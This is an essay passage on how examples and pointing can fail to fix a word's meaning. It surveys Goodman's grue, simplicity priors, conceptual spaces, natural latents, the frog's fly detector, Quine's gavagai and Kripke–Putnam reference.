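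Critics have attacked both the notion of naturalness and Lewis's use of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, some philosophers think that calling one property more natural than another mistakes our own concerns for a feature of the world. Lewis's measure of naturalness requires definitions in terms of microphysics, and Williams admits to having no idea how to define shoes or string that way. Schwarz, in *Against magnetism*, finds no evidence that Lewis ever held the view that naturalness helps determine what words mean. In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz adds that this view ignores the conventions on which Lewis based linguistic meaning, and that it could hide words' meanings from competent speakers. Chalmers, in *Twentieth Excursus*, finds the general idea interesting but sees little reason to believe the radical versions, in which the world fixes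 content largely independently of how our minds work.

Even if magnetism is true, it gives learners limited help. Naturalness decides between candidates that fit a person's behaviour equally well, but when someone misunderstands a word, one candidate usually fits better. Suppose the hearer at the zoo takes "tiger" to mean *striped thing* and applies it to zebras and shirts. That behaviour fits *striped thing* better than *tiger*, so on Lewis's own principles it is strong evidence that the hearer means *striped thing*. The greater naturalness of *tiger*, if it is more natural, does not correct the mistake. Where the hearer's behaviour fits both candidates equally well, as with *green* and *grue* before t, Lewis's default would assign *green* to both speaker and hearer.

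### Simplicity, and the language that measures it

Many statisticians and computer scientists would prefer "green" because it is shorter than "examined before t and green, or not examined before t and blue". A *simplicity prior* gives each hypothesis a starting weight that shrinks as its description gets longer, typically 2^(−L) for a description of L bits.

Suppose that "all emeralds are green" takes 5 bits and "all emeralds are grue" takes 25. The first hypothesis then starts with 2^20 times the weight of the second, or about a million times. Both hypotheses predict, with certainty, that every emerald examined before t will be green. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observation, which is 1 in both cases, so

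P(green | emeralds so far) / P(grue | emeralds so far) = P(green) / P(grue) = 2^20.

The ratio stays at a million to one in favor of green however many emeralds turn up before t. The preference for green comes entirely from the starting weights, which come from the lengths. If "grue" and "bleen" are the short words, the ratio is reversed, and the same emeralds don't change it either.

Lewis knew a more extreme version of this trick, which Williams recounts. For any theory T, however complicated, we can introduce a predicate F that means "is such that T holds". The whole theory can then be stated as "something is F". Lewis's remedy was to measure simplicity only in a language whose basic predicates stand for perfectly natural properties, which makes the simplicity account depend on the naturalness account. Williams also considers using an ordinary language such as English as the standard.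 If French speakers apply "vert" to a range of shades slightly bluer than those we call "green", a theory that favours whatever English has a word for would wrongly imply that "vert" means green.

There is a good defence of simplicity against the charge that it is arbitrary, because a poor choice of language does limited harm to a learner who gets corrected. One such learner answers a series of yes-or-no questions, each time giving the answer supported by the greater total weight of hypotheses not yet ruled out.

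1. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the surviving weight, because the hypotheses that favoured the wrong answer drop out.
2. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, provided that no complete description forms the beginning of another. After m mistakes, at most 2^(−m) is left.
3. The true hypothesis never drops out, so at least 2^(−L) is always left, where L is the length of its description. Hence 2^(−L) ≤ 2^(−m), and m ≤ L.

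A learner whose language needs 25 bits to state the truth therefore makes at most 25 mistakes, however long the series. If the language needs only 5 bits, the limit is 5. But the proof depends on the learner finding out about each mistake. Someone who receives a fixed set of examples and then has to classify everything else without feedback may go on using the wrong concept indefinitely.

### Convex regions of a quality space

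Quine spoke of things as more or less similar, and the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors represented similarity geometrically. In his *conceptual spaces*, each dimension is a quality, such as the hue, saturation or brightness of a colour, and nearby points stand for similar things. A property corresponds to a region of the space. Gärdenfors proposed in 1990 that a property is natural only if its region is *convex*, meaning that whenever two points lie in the region, so does every point between them.

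The region for *green* is convex, because any shade between two greens is green. Testing *grue* requires another dimension, for the time at which a thing is first examined. A deep green stone first examined one day before t and a slightly greenish blue stone first examined three days after t are both grue. The point halfway between them represents a bluish-green stone first examined one day after t. If that hue still counts as green, the stone is not grue, so the region for *grue* is not convex.

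Convexity would make examples much more informative. A learner who knows that a concept is convex, and who has seen a yellowish green and a bluish green, can infer that all the colours between them are green too. The examples do not show how far the region extends beyond them, so the learner could still mistake *green* for a smaller or larger convex region. For colour words and other single-domain properties, there is also an evolutionary argument for convexity, due to Gerhard Jäger. Strößner, in *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces*, accepts it but says that it does not carry over easily to most nouns, which involve several domains at once. An apple, for example, has a colour, a shape, a taste and more.

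Combining several dimensions causes a further problem, which *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) tries to solve. Children get taller as they get older, and a region for *child* ought to reflect that. Suppose we measure distance by adding the difference in age to the difference in height. A point then counts as between two others if its age and height are both between theirs. A convex region that contains a two-year-old of 85 cm and a twelve-year-old of 150 cm must then also contain a two-year-old of 150 cm. The paper replaces convex regions with *star-shaped* ones, which need only have some central point such that every point between it and a member is also in the region. Mormann argues that convexity often fails to separate natural colour predicates from the others. He prefers weaker conditions that don't require a space with distances, such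 as *connectedness*, which means roughly that the region is in one piece.

Not every convex region is natural, either. Cutting the region for *green* in half gives two convex pieces that nobody has a word for. Douven and Gärdenfors (2019), in *What are natural concepts?*, propose that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space, so a good concept has to belong to a good division of the whole space. This excludes the half-greens but doesn't address a learner whose space has different axes. If one axis put green things examined before t next to blue things examined later, *grue* would be convex and *green* would not. Scholz (2023), in *Conceptual Spaces*, says that the larger issue behind Goodman's riddle is what justifies our inferential practice. Geometry can describe the similarities we rely on, but we need something else to show that they are the right ones.

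### Whether different learners converge

These worries would matter less if learners tended to end up with the same concepts whatever they started from. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn to summarise the world in approximately the same ways, and that these summaries will be roughly the concepts humans use.

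The essay *Natural Latents* introduces the kind of summary he has in mind with an example. Alice draws random green and purple lines. She copies only the green lines and sends the copy to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. You need only her green lines to predict Bob's picture from Alice's. Once you know the green lines, seeing one picture doesn't help you predict the other any further, and you can read the green lines off either picture alone. A variable with both of these properties is a *natural latent*.

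Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about two agents who make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables. If one agent's variable is a natural latent, that agent is guaranteed to be able to express it in the other's terms, and no weaker condition guarantees this without further assumptions. The core of the proof is short in the exact case. Suppose Carol thinks in terms of the green lines, while Dan has some other variable D that accounts for everything the two pictures have in common. Given D, the pictures are independent, so what Carol reads off the first is independent of what she reads off the second. But the two readings always agree. Independent readings can always agree only if D leaves no uncertainty about them, so D must determine the green lines.

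The theorem shows that agents who already make the same predictions need not have concepts that the others can't understand. It does not solve Goodman's riddle, because people who project "green" and people who project "grue" make different predictions about emeralds after t. A later version of *Natural Latents* (2025) says that even agents who make the same predictions still have to work out which words refer to which latents over which parts of the world.

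The evidence that real learners converge is suggestive at best. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to keep the smallest summary that still supports good predictions, and systems that cannot trust any single input to keep what many inputs reveal. Both pressures favour natural latents. Separately trained image-recognition networks develop some of the same features, such as edge detectors. However, these networks have similar designs and were trained on photographs that people took of things that interest people, which might be enough to explain the agreement. *Natural Abstractions* (2023) supplies formal proofs of several of Wentworth's theoretical results, but criticises the research programme's progress and methods. A better test would compare learners with different senses, data and purposes.

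### When the giver and the receiver have different preferences

The difficulty also arises with words less odd than "grue". Suppose a teacher explains a word by showing a lizard, a snake and a crocodile. A pupil who groups animals by build will say the word does not apply to a sparrow, but the teacher, who groups them by descent, putting an ancestor together with all its descendants, will say it does. Crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, so any common ancestor of the three examples is also an ancestor of sparrows.

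Someone could defend either grouping as simple, useful, or true to real resemblances among animals. In *Natural Kinds*, Hacking (2007) asks whether biological classifications are natural because they represent form and function or because they capture evolutionary history. He reads Goodman as claiming only that some kinds are relevant to some purposes.

Suppose that the receiver ranks concepts in some order and settles on the first that fits the examples. The examples then convey the intended concept if and only if it comes first, among those that fit, in the *receiver's* order. The teacher's own order matters only as a guide to choosing examples, and it is a good guide only as far as the receiver shares it. Most people who watch someone point at an emerald and say "green" rank *green* above *grue*, as the speaker does. The pupils shown the three reptiles may not share their teacher's order,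 and the teacher will not find out until one of them gives a bird as another example.

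## Concepts that share all their instances

Two different concepts are *coextensive* if they apply to exactly the same things, as *being George Washington* and *being the first President* do. Even a complete list of instances cannot distinguish them. The standard example comes from Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), in which the terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" perhaps apply to the same creatures but differ in meaning. A pupil who had seen every such creature and been taught one word for them could understand it in either sense and never apply it to the wrong animal.

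(Quine was right to say "perhaps". A patient who lives on dialysis after a surgeon has removed both kidneys has a heart and no kidney. Philosophers set such patients aside for the sake of a simple example.)

### Asking about possible cases

Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, imagined two linguists studying the German of a man called Karl. They agree on which objects in the world Karl would call a "Pferd", but one translates the word as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, Karl's verdicts on actual animals fit both translations. The German words for "unicorn" and "goblin" apply to nothing at all, so even a dictionary that swapped their translations would fit his verdicts on actual objects as well as the correct one does.

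Carnap took Quine to hold that no fact makes one such entry right and another wrong. He replied that the linguist can test the entries by asking about possible cases. The linguist describes an animal like a horse but with one horn in the middle of its forehead, or shows a picture of one, and asks Karl whether he would call it a "Pferd". If Karl says no, that supports "horse", and if he says yes, it supports "horse or unicorn". Karl does not have to believe that the animal exists. If he were a robot, an investigator with a detailed enough blueprint could calculate his answer without asking him.

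The method will not always give a clear result. Karl rarely hesitates over whether an actual animal is human, but he may have no answer about a creature halfway between a human and a lion, because he has never had to classify one.

### Intension as a function

Carnap also treated intensions formally. A *state-description* lists, for every basic sentence of a language, either that sentence or its negation, and so describes one way the world might be. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains, a word's actual extension depends on which state-description is true, but its intension does not. David Lewis credited Carnap with the idea that an intension is a function that takes a possible circumstance and returns the word's extension there.

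Suppose a language has only four basic sentences: "Ann has a heart", "Ann has a kidney", "Bob has a heart" and "Bob has a kidney". It therefore has 2^4 = 16 state-descriptions. H(w) is the set of people who have a heart in circumstance w, and K(w) is the set who have a kidney in w.

- If both people have both organs, H(w) = K(w) = {Ann, Bob}.
- If Bob lacks a kidney but nothing else is missing, H(w) = {Ann, Bob} and K(w) = {Ann}.

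H and K give the same set in four of the 16 circumstances and different sets in the other 12, so they are different functions. A complete list of actual instances shows a function's value only in the actual circumstance. There are 2^32 functions (about 4.3 billion) from these 16 circumstances to sets of people, and 2^30 of them (about 1.1 billion) match the list.

This account separates *heart* from *kidney*, but it cannot separate *triangular* (having three angles) from *trilateral* (having three sides). A closed flat figure with straight sides has as many angles as sides, whatever else is true of the world. The two words therefore have the same extension in every possible circumstance, and there is only one function for both. (If a language treats both words as basic, some of its state-descriptions will include a three-angled figure without three sides. Carnap suggested "meaning postulates",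 which would exclude descriptions of that kind.)

Having three angles still seems to be a different condition from having three sides. One child can sort figures by counting corners and another by counting sides. Carnap's function records which figures meet a condition, but not what meeting it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) calls distinctions between necessarily equivalent contents hyperintensional, and notes that some philosophers try to explain them away. With "woodchuck" and "whistle-pig", two names for one animal, the difference may lie only in the words. That is harder to say of the two children, because they are counting different things.

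Carnap saw a related difficulty about belief, since someone can believe one sentence and disbelieve another that is logically equivalent to it. He therefore introduced a stricter relation, *intensional isomorphism*. Corfield's *intension* records that this relation also requires the corresponding parts of the two sentences to be equivalent. "Three-angled" and "three-sided" fail that test because *angle* and *side* have different intensions. But the test works by comparing parts, so it could not separate two simple words that applied to the same things in every circumstance.

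### What a frog's detector stands for

A frog flicks out its tongue when its visual system detects something small, dark and moving, which in a pond is usually a fly. Suppose, for simplicity, that the flies, the small dark moving things and the frog food in this pond are all the same things. These instances then don't determine which of the three the frog's detector stands for, and we can't ask the frog about possible cases.

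Outside the pond, the concepts "food" and "small dark moving thing" do not always apply to the same things. A frog surrounded by dead flies will starve because it does not recognise motionless flies as food, according to Indiana Public Media's *You Can't Eat What You Can't See* (2019). Allen's *A Tale of Two Froggies* starts from the fact that frogs will also swallow lead pellets that an experimenter flicks past them. A frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake if its detector stands for food, but if the detector stands for small dark moving things, the frog classified the pellet correctly and just got no nourishment from it.

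The simplest theory is that a signal stands for whatever causes it. Both flies and pellets cause the frog's signal, so it would stand for *fly or pellet*, and the frog would be right again. Any apparent mistake would only add another cause to what the signal stands for. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor made this famous as the *disjunction problem*. A better theory needs a way to determine which of a signal's causes are part of its meaning.

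Fred Dretske proposed that a signal stands for what it has the function of indicating. Things can fail at their functions, as hearts sometimes do, so this allows for mistakes. But it is hard to say what a signal's function is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes Dretske's example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north.

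Dretske then restricted determinate content to creatures that can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. In such creatures, the signal could not stand for a fixed list of cues. The restriction seems to imply that inborn senses never misrepresent anything and that the frog's detector has no definite content.

He also suggested that training can supply the function. A teacher trains a pupil on dogs until some state of the pupil's brain responds to them, and the same response to a fox after training is a mistake. Fodor objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* recounts, that a fox would have produced the same response just before the training ended, so the pupil could equally have learned *dog or fox*. Adding that the teacher meant *dog* doesn't help, because the theory was supposed to explain meaning without assuming it.

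Ruth Millikan looks at the part of the animal that uses the signal. The function of the frog's prey-catching system is to feed the frog. When the system did this in the past, and so helped frogs survive, the signal occurred when food was present. The signal's content is therefore *frog food*, and a frog that swallows a pellet is mistaken.

Critics object that those occasions required more than food. The fly also had to be free of infection, and no crow could be nearby, so the content would seem to be *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. Millikan answers that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries such detailed information. Paul Pietroski raised a different objection with a story about colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation makes some of them respond to red and enjoy it, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from their predators, the snorf,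 in the valley. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, their inner state means *no snorf here*, although they may never have seen a snorf and would happily join a crowd of them around a red flag.

For Karen Neander, a sensory signal stands for what natural selection favoured the system for *responding to*. A frog's eye cannot respond to nutritional value, or to whether an insect belongs to the order of flies, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. The signal's content is roughly *small, dark, moving thing*. It is not *pattern of light on the retina*, she argues, because the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

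Her answer fits what frogs do, but it implies that a frog makes no mistake about a pellet. A frog can still make other mistakes. One with brain damage, for example, may snap at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. The theory is also limited to the senses. Tomorrow does not cause a thought about tomorrow, so something else has to explain what that thought is about.

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor objects to every appeal to natural selection. He imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias for market. The ones that sell best happen to have elaborate roots, but she selects them *for* their price, because she has price in mind. Natural selection has no mind, so he argues that it cannot favour a frog's snapping at flies over its snapping at black dots when both bring in the same meals.

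*Darwin and Disjunction* replies that a state counts as a solution to a problem of survival only under some descriptions. That seems right, since the flies' nutrients, not their colour, kept the frogs alive. But the colour helped to trigger the tongue, so it also contributed to the meal. Selection favoured the detector for a chain of effects, from responding to dark specks to nourishing the frog. Millikan and Neander pick different links in this chain as the detector's content, and the history of selection does not obviously determine which link is the content.

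Fodor's own theory, *asymmetric dependence*, uses no history. A signal means *fly* if:

1. it is a law that flies cause the signal;
2. other things cause it only because flies do, while flies do not cause it only because the other things do;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivate at a bell only because they first salivated at food. That dependence does not make salivation mean *food*. The frog's detector responds to pellets only because it responds to flies, so it does not stand for pellets.

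But if all flies turned white, they would no longer trigger the detector, while dark pellets still would. The response to flies seems to depend on the response to small dark moving things, so the theory appears to imply Neander's answer after all. Critics raise a similar problem about dogs and the images that dogs cast on the eye. They also ask why foxes should trigger a brain state only because dogs do, unless that state already means *dog*.

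Nicholas Agar combines these answers into *small, dark, moving frog food*. Manolo Martínez prefers something like *fly*, because belonging to a natural kind explains why the other properties so often occur together. This idea is close to Lewis's naturalness. In 2021, Bergman defended the view that what the frog represents is indeterminate, but harmlessly so, like the meaning of a vague word. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* observes that we are reluctant to accept this, even when we disagree about whether a neuron represents prey, a flying insect or a black dot.

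Allen thinks the choice depends on what one wants to explain, and for the frog this seems the most sensible conclusion. *Small, dark, moving thing* predicts when the tongue will come out, and *frog food* explains why frogs have the detector at all. Someone who knew both facts would only have to decide which to call "content".

### Whether the difference is idle

One might argue that the difference between coextensive concepts doesn't matter in practice, because we use concepts to sort things and coextensive concepts sort everything in the same way. In the pond, for example, *fly* and *small dark moving thing* predict the same snaps and meals.

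The dark specks in a pond may all be food at one time but not at another. Allen compares a frog that lived before lead pellets existed with its descendant, the first of the line to encounter one. Their visual systems are the same, so the ancestor would have swallowed a pellet too. Responding to food was therefore already different from responding to dark specks, even if nothing in the ancestor's life revealed the difference.

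For most pairs of properties that coincide in a sample, something outside the sample has one property but not the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* uses *equilateral* and *equiangular* as an example of coextensive properties of triangles. Even these differ among four-sided figures, since a rhombus can have equal sides without having equal angles.

| Two properties | Where they coincide | A case that separates them |
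|---|---|---|
| fly / small dark moving thing | the simplified pond | a flicked lead pellet, or a dead fly |
| towards less oxygen / towards local magnetic north | the bacteria's usual home | a bar magnet held nearby |
| red / free of snorf | the kimu's hilltops | a red flag among the snorf |
| equilateral / equiangular | triangles | a rhombus that is not a square |
| horse / horse or unicorn | all actual animals | a unicorn, which one can only describe |
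| triangular / trilateral | all closed flat figures with straight sides | none |

The pellet and the bar magnet show that an experimenter can sometimes produce a case that was merely possible. If every horse in a set of pictures stands on grass, the grass is a *nuisance attribute* that goes along with the intended concept, and a photographer can separate the two by putting a horse on a beach. Nobody can produce a figure that separates *triangular* from *trilateral*, so the reply is correct as far as sorting goes. The difference can show only in how someone reaches the answer. If a book covers one corner of a triangle, a child who counts sides can still see parts of all three, while a child who counts corners finds only two.

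## What is being pointed at

Most of the learners so far could assume that a new word sorts things into kinds, but pointing alone does not establish even that. In his *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who points at two nuts and says "That is called 'two'". He calls this definition perfectly exact, yet the hearer may think that "two" is a name for this particular group of nuts. Conversely, if the speaker wants to name the group, the hearer may take the name for a number. A hearer could even mistake a person's name for the name of a colour or a point of the compass. Wittgenstein concludes that pointing "can be variously interpreted in every case", in the annotated translation in Shawver's *Aphorism 21-30 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*.

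A teacher can show what sort of word "two" is by saying "This *number* is called 'two'", but only to someone who already understands "number". If the teacher explains "number" in other words, those may need explaining too. Wittgenstein rejects the conclusion that there is no last definition, comparing it to the claim that a road has no last house because someone could always build another. Explanations can stop once the hearer uses "two" as the teacher intended, and whether the teacher needs the word "number" for this depends on the hearer and the occasion.

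Wittgenstein's example of a chess piece, in Shawver's *Aphorism 31-38 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, shows more clearly what the hearer has to bring. Someone who hears "This is the king" learns how to use the piece only if they already know the game and are missing only the shape of the king. They may have learned board games by watching, without being able to state any rules. The explanation works because "the place for it was already prepared". The children who learned "chromium" from one or two requests had a place for it because they already used other colour words, while a baby has no such place. Wittgenstein complains that Augustine's account of how children learn to speak treats the child as a traveller in a foreign country, who already has a language, just not this one. He suggests instead that adults train small children to do things with words, such as fetching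 what someone asks for, before the children can ask what anything is called.

Someone might object that the hearer needs no such training and only has to guess whether the teacher is pointing to the shape, the colour or the number. Wittgenstein answers that whether someone pointed to the shape depends on what happened before and after, just as moving a piece of wood is a chess move only because of the game around it. The gesture alone doesn't determine this, since someone who points to the shape of a sheet of paper and then to its colour will probably make the same gesture twice. The teacher's attention doesn't determine it either. People attend to a shape in many ways, such as tracing it or squinting to blur the colour, and none of these happens every time. Even a hearer who saw the teacher's eyes follow the outline, and felt whatever the teacher felt, could still take the word "circle"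 differently.

This is a good argument against identifying "meaning the shape" with a particular feeling or movement. It is weaker against the view that the teacher has an intention, which is not a feeling and can show in many ways.

### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

Quine argued in 1960 that even all the observable circumstances together can fail to settle what a word applies to. In his example, a linguist is studying a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai".

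1. The linguist says "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether speakers agree. They agree when they see a rabbit and not otherwise, so the linguist translates the whole one-word sentence as "There's a rabbit".
2. This does not show which *things* the word applies to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part, such as a foot still on its leg, and a rabbit stage, which is a brief slice of a rabbit's life.
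3. Anyone who points at one of these points at the others too.
4. Questions about sameness might separate them. The linguist points to an ear and then to a foot and asks, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The answer should be yes if a gavagai is a rabbit, and no if it is a rabbit part.
5. To ask this, the linguist must already have translated some expression as "is the same as". If the expression really means "is part of the same rabbit as", speakers who are talking about rabbit parts will also say yes.
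6. The same goes for plurals, number words and the rest of the machinery for counting things. A change in the translation of "gavagai" can always be offset by changes elsewhere.
7. Several translations therefore fit everything that speakers do, and no fact makes just one of them correct.

The table shows how the changes offset one another in the answers to "Is this the same gavagai as that?"

| "Gavagai" | "Is the same as" | Ear, then foot, of one rabbit | Ears of two rabbits | One rabbit, morning and evening |
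|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | is the same as | yes | no | yes |
| undetached rabbit part | is part of the same rabbit as | yes | no | yes |
| rabbit stage | is a stage of the same rabbit as | yes | no | yes |

These rival concepts apply to different things, since a rabbit is neither one of its feet nor a moment of its life. In this they differ from *creature with a heart* and *creature with a kidney*, which are perhaps coextensive. But the things they apply to always turn up together, so no new scene can separate the concepts the way a horse on a beach separates *horse* from *grass*.

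The last step goes well beyond saying that the linguist doesn't know what the word refers to. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (George, 2014) explains why Quine thought the step was justified. For Quine, to say that a foreign word refers to rabbits is only to choose a translation manual that pairs it with "rabbit", so if two manuals fit all the behaviour equally well, there is no further fact about which one is right. We tend to think of reference differently, as a relation like fatherhood, which exists whether or not anyone can detect it.

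### White rabbits and rabbit ears

Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that the strange translations fail when "gavagai" combines with other words. *Gavagai again* (Williams 2007) presents Evans's challenge as a choice between three bad options. One test case is a brown rabbit with a white foot, on the assumption that "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts.

- If "white" applies to white things, the foot is both white and a rabbit part, so the brown rabbit makes "There's a white rabbit" true.
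- If "white" applies to the parts of white rabbits, that problem disappears, but "white house" comes out wrong.
- If "white" applies to the parts of any white thing, houses cause no trouble. But the foot is a white thing and its toes are parts of it, so "There's a white rabbit" is true again.

Williams answers that what "white" applies to depends on the topic. When the topic is rabbits, the word applies to a part if the whole rabbit is white, and when the topic is feet, it applies if the whole foot is white.

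Jerry Fodor's objection to the rabbit-part translation is harder to answer. A bit of a rabbit's ear is part of both a rabbit and an ear. If "rabbit" and "ear" both apply to parts, "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" should be true, but no ordinary speaker would accept it. Williams considers replying that the sentence is true only if the topic changes halfway through. But topics do sometimes change within a sentence, and he finds no good reason why the topic could not change in this one. He regards Fodor's sentence as a serious problem for the translation.

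Rabbit stages do better, although Evans doubted that they could handle tense, since a stage exists only for a moment. Williams counts "A rabbit was running and is now sitting still" as true if a present stage is sitting and an earlier stage of the same rabbit was running. The translator must similarly count all the stages of one rabbit as one, because a rabbit that spends all Tuesday in a hutch has countless stages.

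Williams concludes that there is a strong initial case for indeterminacy between whole rabbits and rabbit stages, unless something besides fit with speakers' behaviour favours one of them. Simplicity might favour whole rabbits, because his stage translation needs an extra relation to link the stages of a rabbit, and his part translation needs a further one to link its parts. That gives a linguist a reason to choose "rabbit", but it is a reply to Quine only if simplicity also helps to make a translation correct, much as Lewis thought naturalness did.

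### Whether behaviour is all there is

Scott Soames attacked Quine's assumption that if anything settles what "gavagai" means, observable behaviour does. He objects that other sciences routinely accept unobserved facts that the observations support but do not guarantee (Byrne 2023, *Soames on Quine and Davidson*). Quine's reason for treating language differently was that we each learn it by observing what other people say and do. He inferred that there is nothing more to meaning than overt behaviour can show. Byrne replies that people also learned about atoms from observable evidence, and that this does not mean observable facts determine whether there are atoms.

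That reply seems decisive against the argument from learning. But Byrne thinks Quine could do better with a broader notion of how people *use* words, which might include what they do with a word in silent thought. The notion would have to be broad enough that use fixes meaning if anything does, but not so broad that "they use 'rabbit' to refer to rabbits" counts as a fact about use, because then use would settle the translation.

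Soames also argues that Quine's conclusion undermines itself. If no fact makes "gavagai" refer to rabbits, then no fact makes the English word "rabbit" refer to them either, and nobody, including Quine, refers to anything or asserts anything. Byrne suggests that Quine should refuse to affirm or deny that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, but admits that a version of the difficulty remains, because Quine would then also have to refuse to affirm that anyone ever asserts anything.

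George's better defence is that "'rabbit' refers to rabbits" is trivial for an English speaker, and the question of what a word refers to has several correct answers only when we are translating someone else's words. *Inscrutability and its Discontents* (McGee, 2005) takes a similar view of one's own language but accepts that reference is inscrutable. George finds a different fault in Quine's argument, which uses speakers' assent and dissent as evidence. Quine needs assent to be publicly observable, so it cannot be a mental act of agreement, but he has no satisfactory account of what it is instead.

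Quine's case therefore shows that pointing and yes-or-no answers do not determine what a word applies to, but it leaves open whether anything else does. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and the Inscrutability of Reference* (Soames, 1999) gives history as one further candidate, meaning how present speakers are connected to earlier ones and the circumstances in which someone introduced the word.

### The same kind as these samples

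Kripke and Putnam gave history this role in the 1970s. On the theory that grew out of their work, someone introduces a word for a kind in the presence of samples, and other people pick it up and pass it on. The word then covers whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples. For "water", the rule is roughly:

x is water if and only if x is the same kind of liquid as this.

The rule fills in the respect that pointing leaves blank, but nobody needs to know yet what the underlying nature is.

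Putnam's best-known argument for this view concerns *Twin Earth*, an imaginary planet whose lakes contain a liquid with all the familiar properties of water but a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and a person on Twin Earth could have described the liquid they called "water" in exactly the same way. Yet according to most philosophers of language, the liquid on Twin Earth is not water. Putnam concluded, as Devitt and Porter (2021) explain in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, that what is in a speaker's mind does not determine what "water" refers to. On Earth the word refers to H₂O because the samples people introduced it for were H₂O. Kripke likewise held that "tiger" would refer to tigers even if an optical illusion had misled everyone about their legs and stripes.

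If this is right, people can use samples to convey more than any of them knows. When a parent points out a lake to a child, both may mean *water* even if neither can tell water from its twin.

### Which kind?

"The same kind as this" picks out one kind only if "this" belongs to only one kind. A tiger is also a cat, a mammal and an animal, and what it shares with a whale is as real as what it shares with another tiger. A sample can also contain more than one substance, as river water does. Philosophers call the difficulty of singling out one kind the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because the theory has to explain what makes a word name the animal *as* a tiger and not *as* a mammal.

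Douglas (2018), in *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism*, illustrates the problem with a cat called Nana. The person who named her saw her for a limited time, and perhaps saw only part of her as she peered round a corner. Why does "Nana" name the whole cat and not that temporal stage or that part? Quine raised the same alternatives. The name's causal history alone does not exclude them, because any causal chain that leads back to Nana also leads back to a stage of her.

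Devitt and Sterelny answer this by adding a description to the causal link. The person who introduces the word must have some idea of what sort of thing it refers to. For instance, "this species of animal" would exclude *mammal*, and "this individual animal" would exclude a stage or a part of the animal.

One drawback is that a mistake in the description can now keep a word from referring to anything. People once took coral for a plant. If whoever introduced the word "coral" meant it to name "this kind of plant", it seems to have named nothing. But the theory was attractive because it let people name things they badly misunderstood.

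The description also needs a definite meaning of its own. Martin Kusch imagines a sceptic who claims that "Kripke" refers to Kripnam, who is Kripke before 2006 and Putnam after that. If we object that the name was meant for an individual, the sceptic replies that by "individual" we mean *quindividual*, which covers things made up of stages of two people.

Douglas responds that the words in the description have causal histories too, and that those histories determine which uses other speakers will accept. English speakers would not accept "individual" for someone who is first Kripke and then Putnam. That is surely true, but the uses they have accepted so far are one more finite set of examples. The response works only if something settles how those examples extend to new cases, and Kripke's sceptic about the plus sign denies that anything does.

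A different answer replaces the description with an ability. On this view, "tiger" refers to tigers because the community that uses the word can recognise tigers. This ability includes telling a tiger from a lion or a cow, so it is not an ability to recognise cats or mammals in general. The view also allows for impure samples, since people can learn to recognise gold even if most of the gold they handle contains other metals.

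A version of the frog problem arises for this view. People who can recognise water would respond in the same way to the liquid on Twin Earth, so the view must explain why they have an ability to recognise *water* and not *clear, drinkable liquid*. Its defenders hold that a community can have an ability to recognise one kind even if a duplicate exists elsewhere. Still, many people use "elm" and "beech" without being able to tell the trees apart, so they must borrow the reference from people who can. The ability to recognise a kind also usually takes practice, so it explains what an established word refers to better than it explains what the first act of pointing conveyed.

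### How people use words for kinds

Kripke and Putnam relied largely on their own judgments about imaginary cases. Devitt and Porter review experiments that put such cases to other people, with mixed results. In 1996 Braisby, Franks and Hampton tested "cat" and other common words with stories modelled on Twin Earth. Only 58% of the answers in one experiment, and 76% in another, matched the causal theory's predictions. Many participants also contradicted themselves by giving the same verdict on two statements: that Tibby was a cat but had turned out not to be a mammal, and that she was not a cat but a robot under Martian control.

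One explanation is that such words are ambiguous, with one meaning that depends on a description and another on underlying nature. But when Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja let participants answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", only 17% did. Genone and Lombrozo proposed instead that a word has a single meaning in which both factors count. A single meaning makes it harder to explain why people's answers shift with context.

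Devitt and Porter suspected that the questions were flawed, since asking people what a word refers to tests their theories about language, and asking them to agree or disagree with a sentence gives them wording they might not have used themselves. They asked participants to write their own statements instead. In the story, medieval researchers described the "catoblepas", an animal like a bull with a head too heavy to lift, scales on its back and poisonous breath. No such animal ever existed, but the descriptions came from sightings of wildebeest. "Catoblepas" refers to wildebeest if the causal theory is right, but if the description fixes the reference, there have never been any catoblepas.

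Devitt and Porter hoped that this purer test would support the causal theory. Instead they found evidence for both factors, and participants again contradicted each other and themselves. They conclude that no single theory fits all words for natural kinds. They also criticize their own test and some earlier ones, because they think people who meet an unfamiliar word or a fantastic story may not be competent to use the word.

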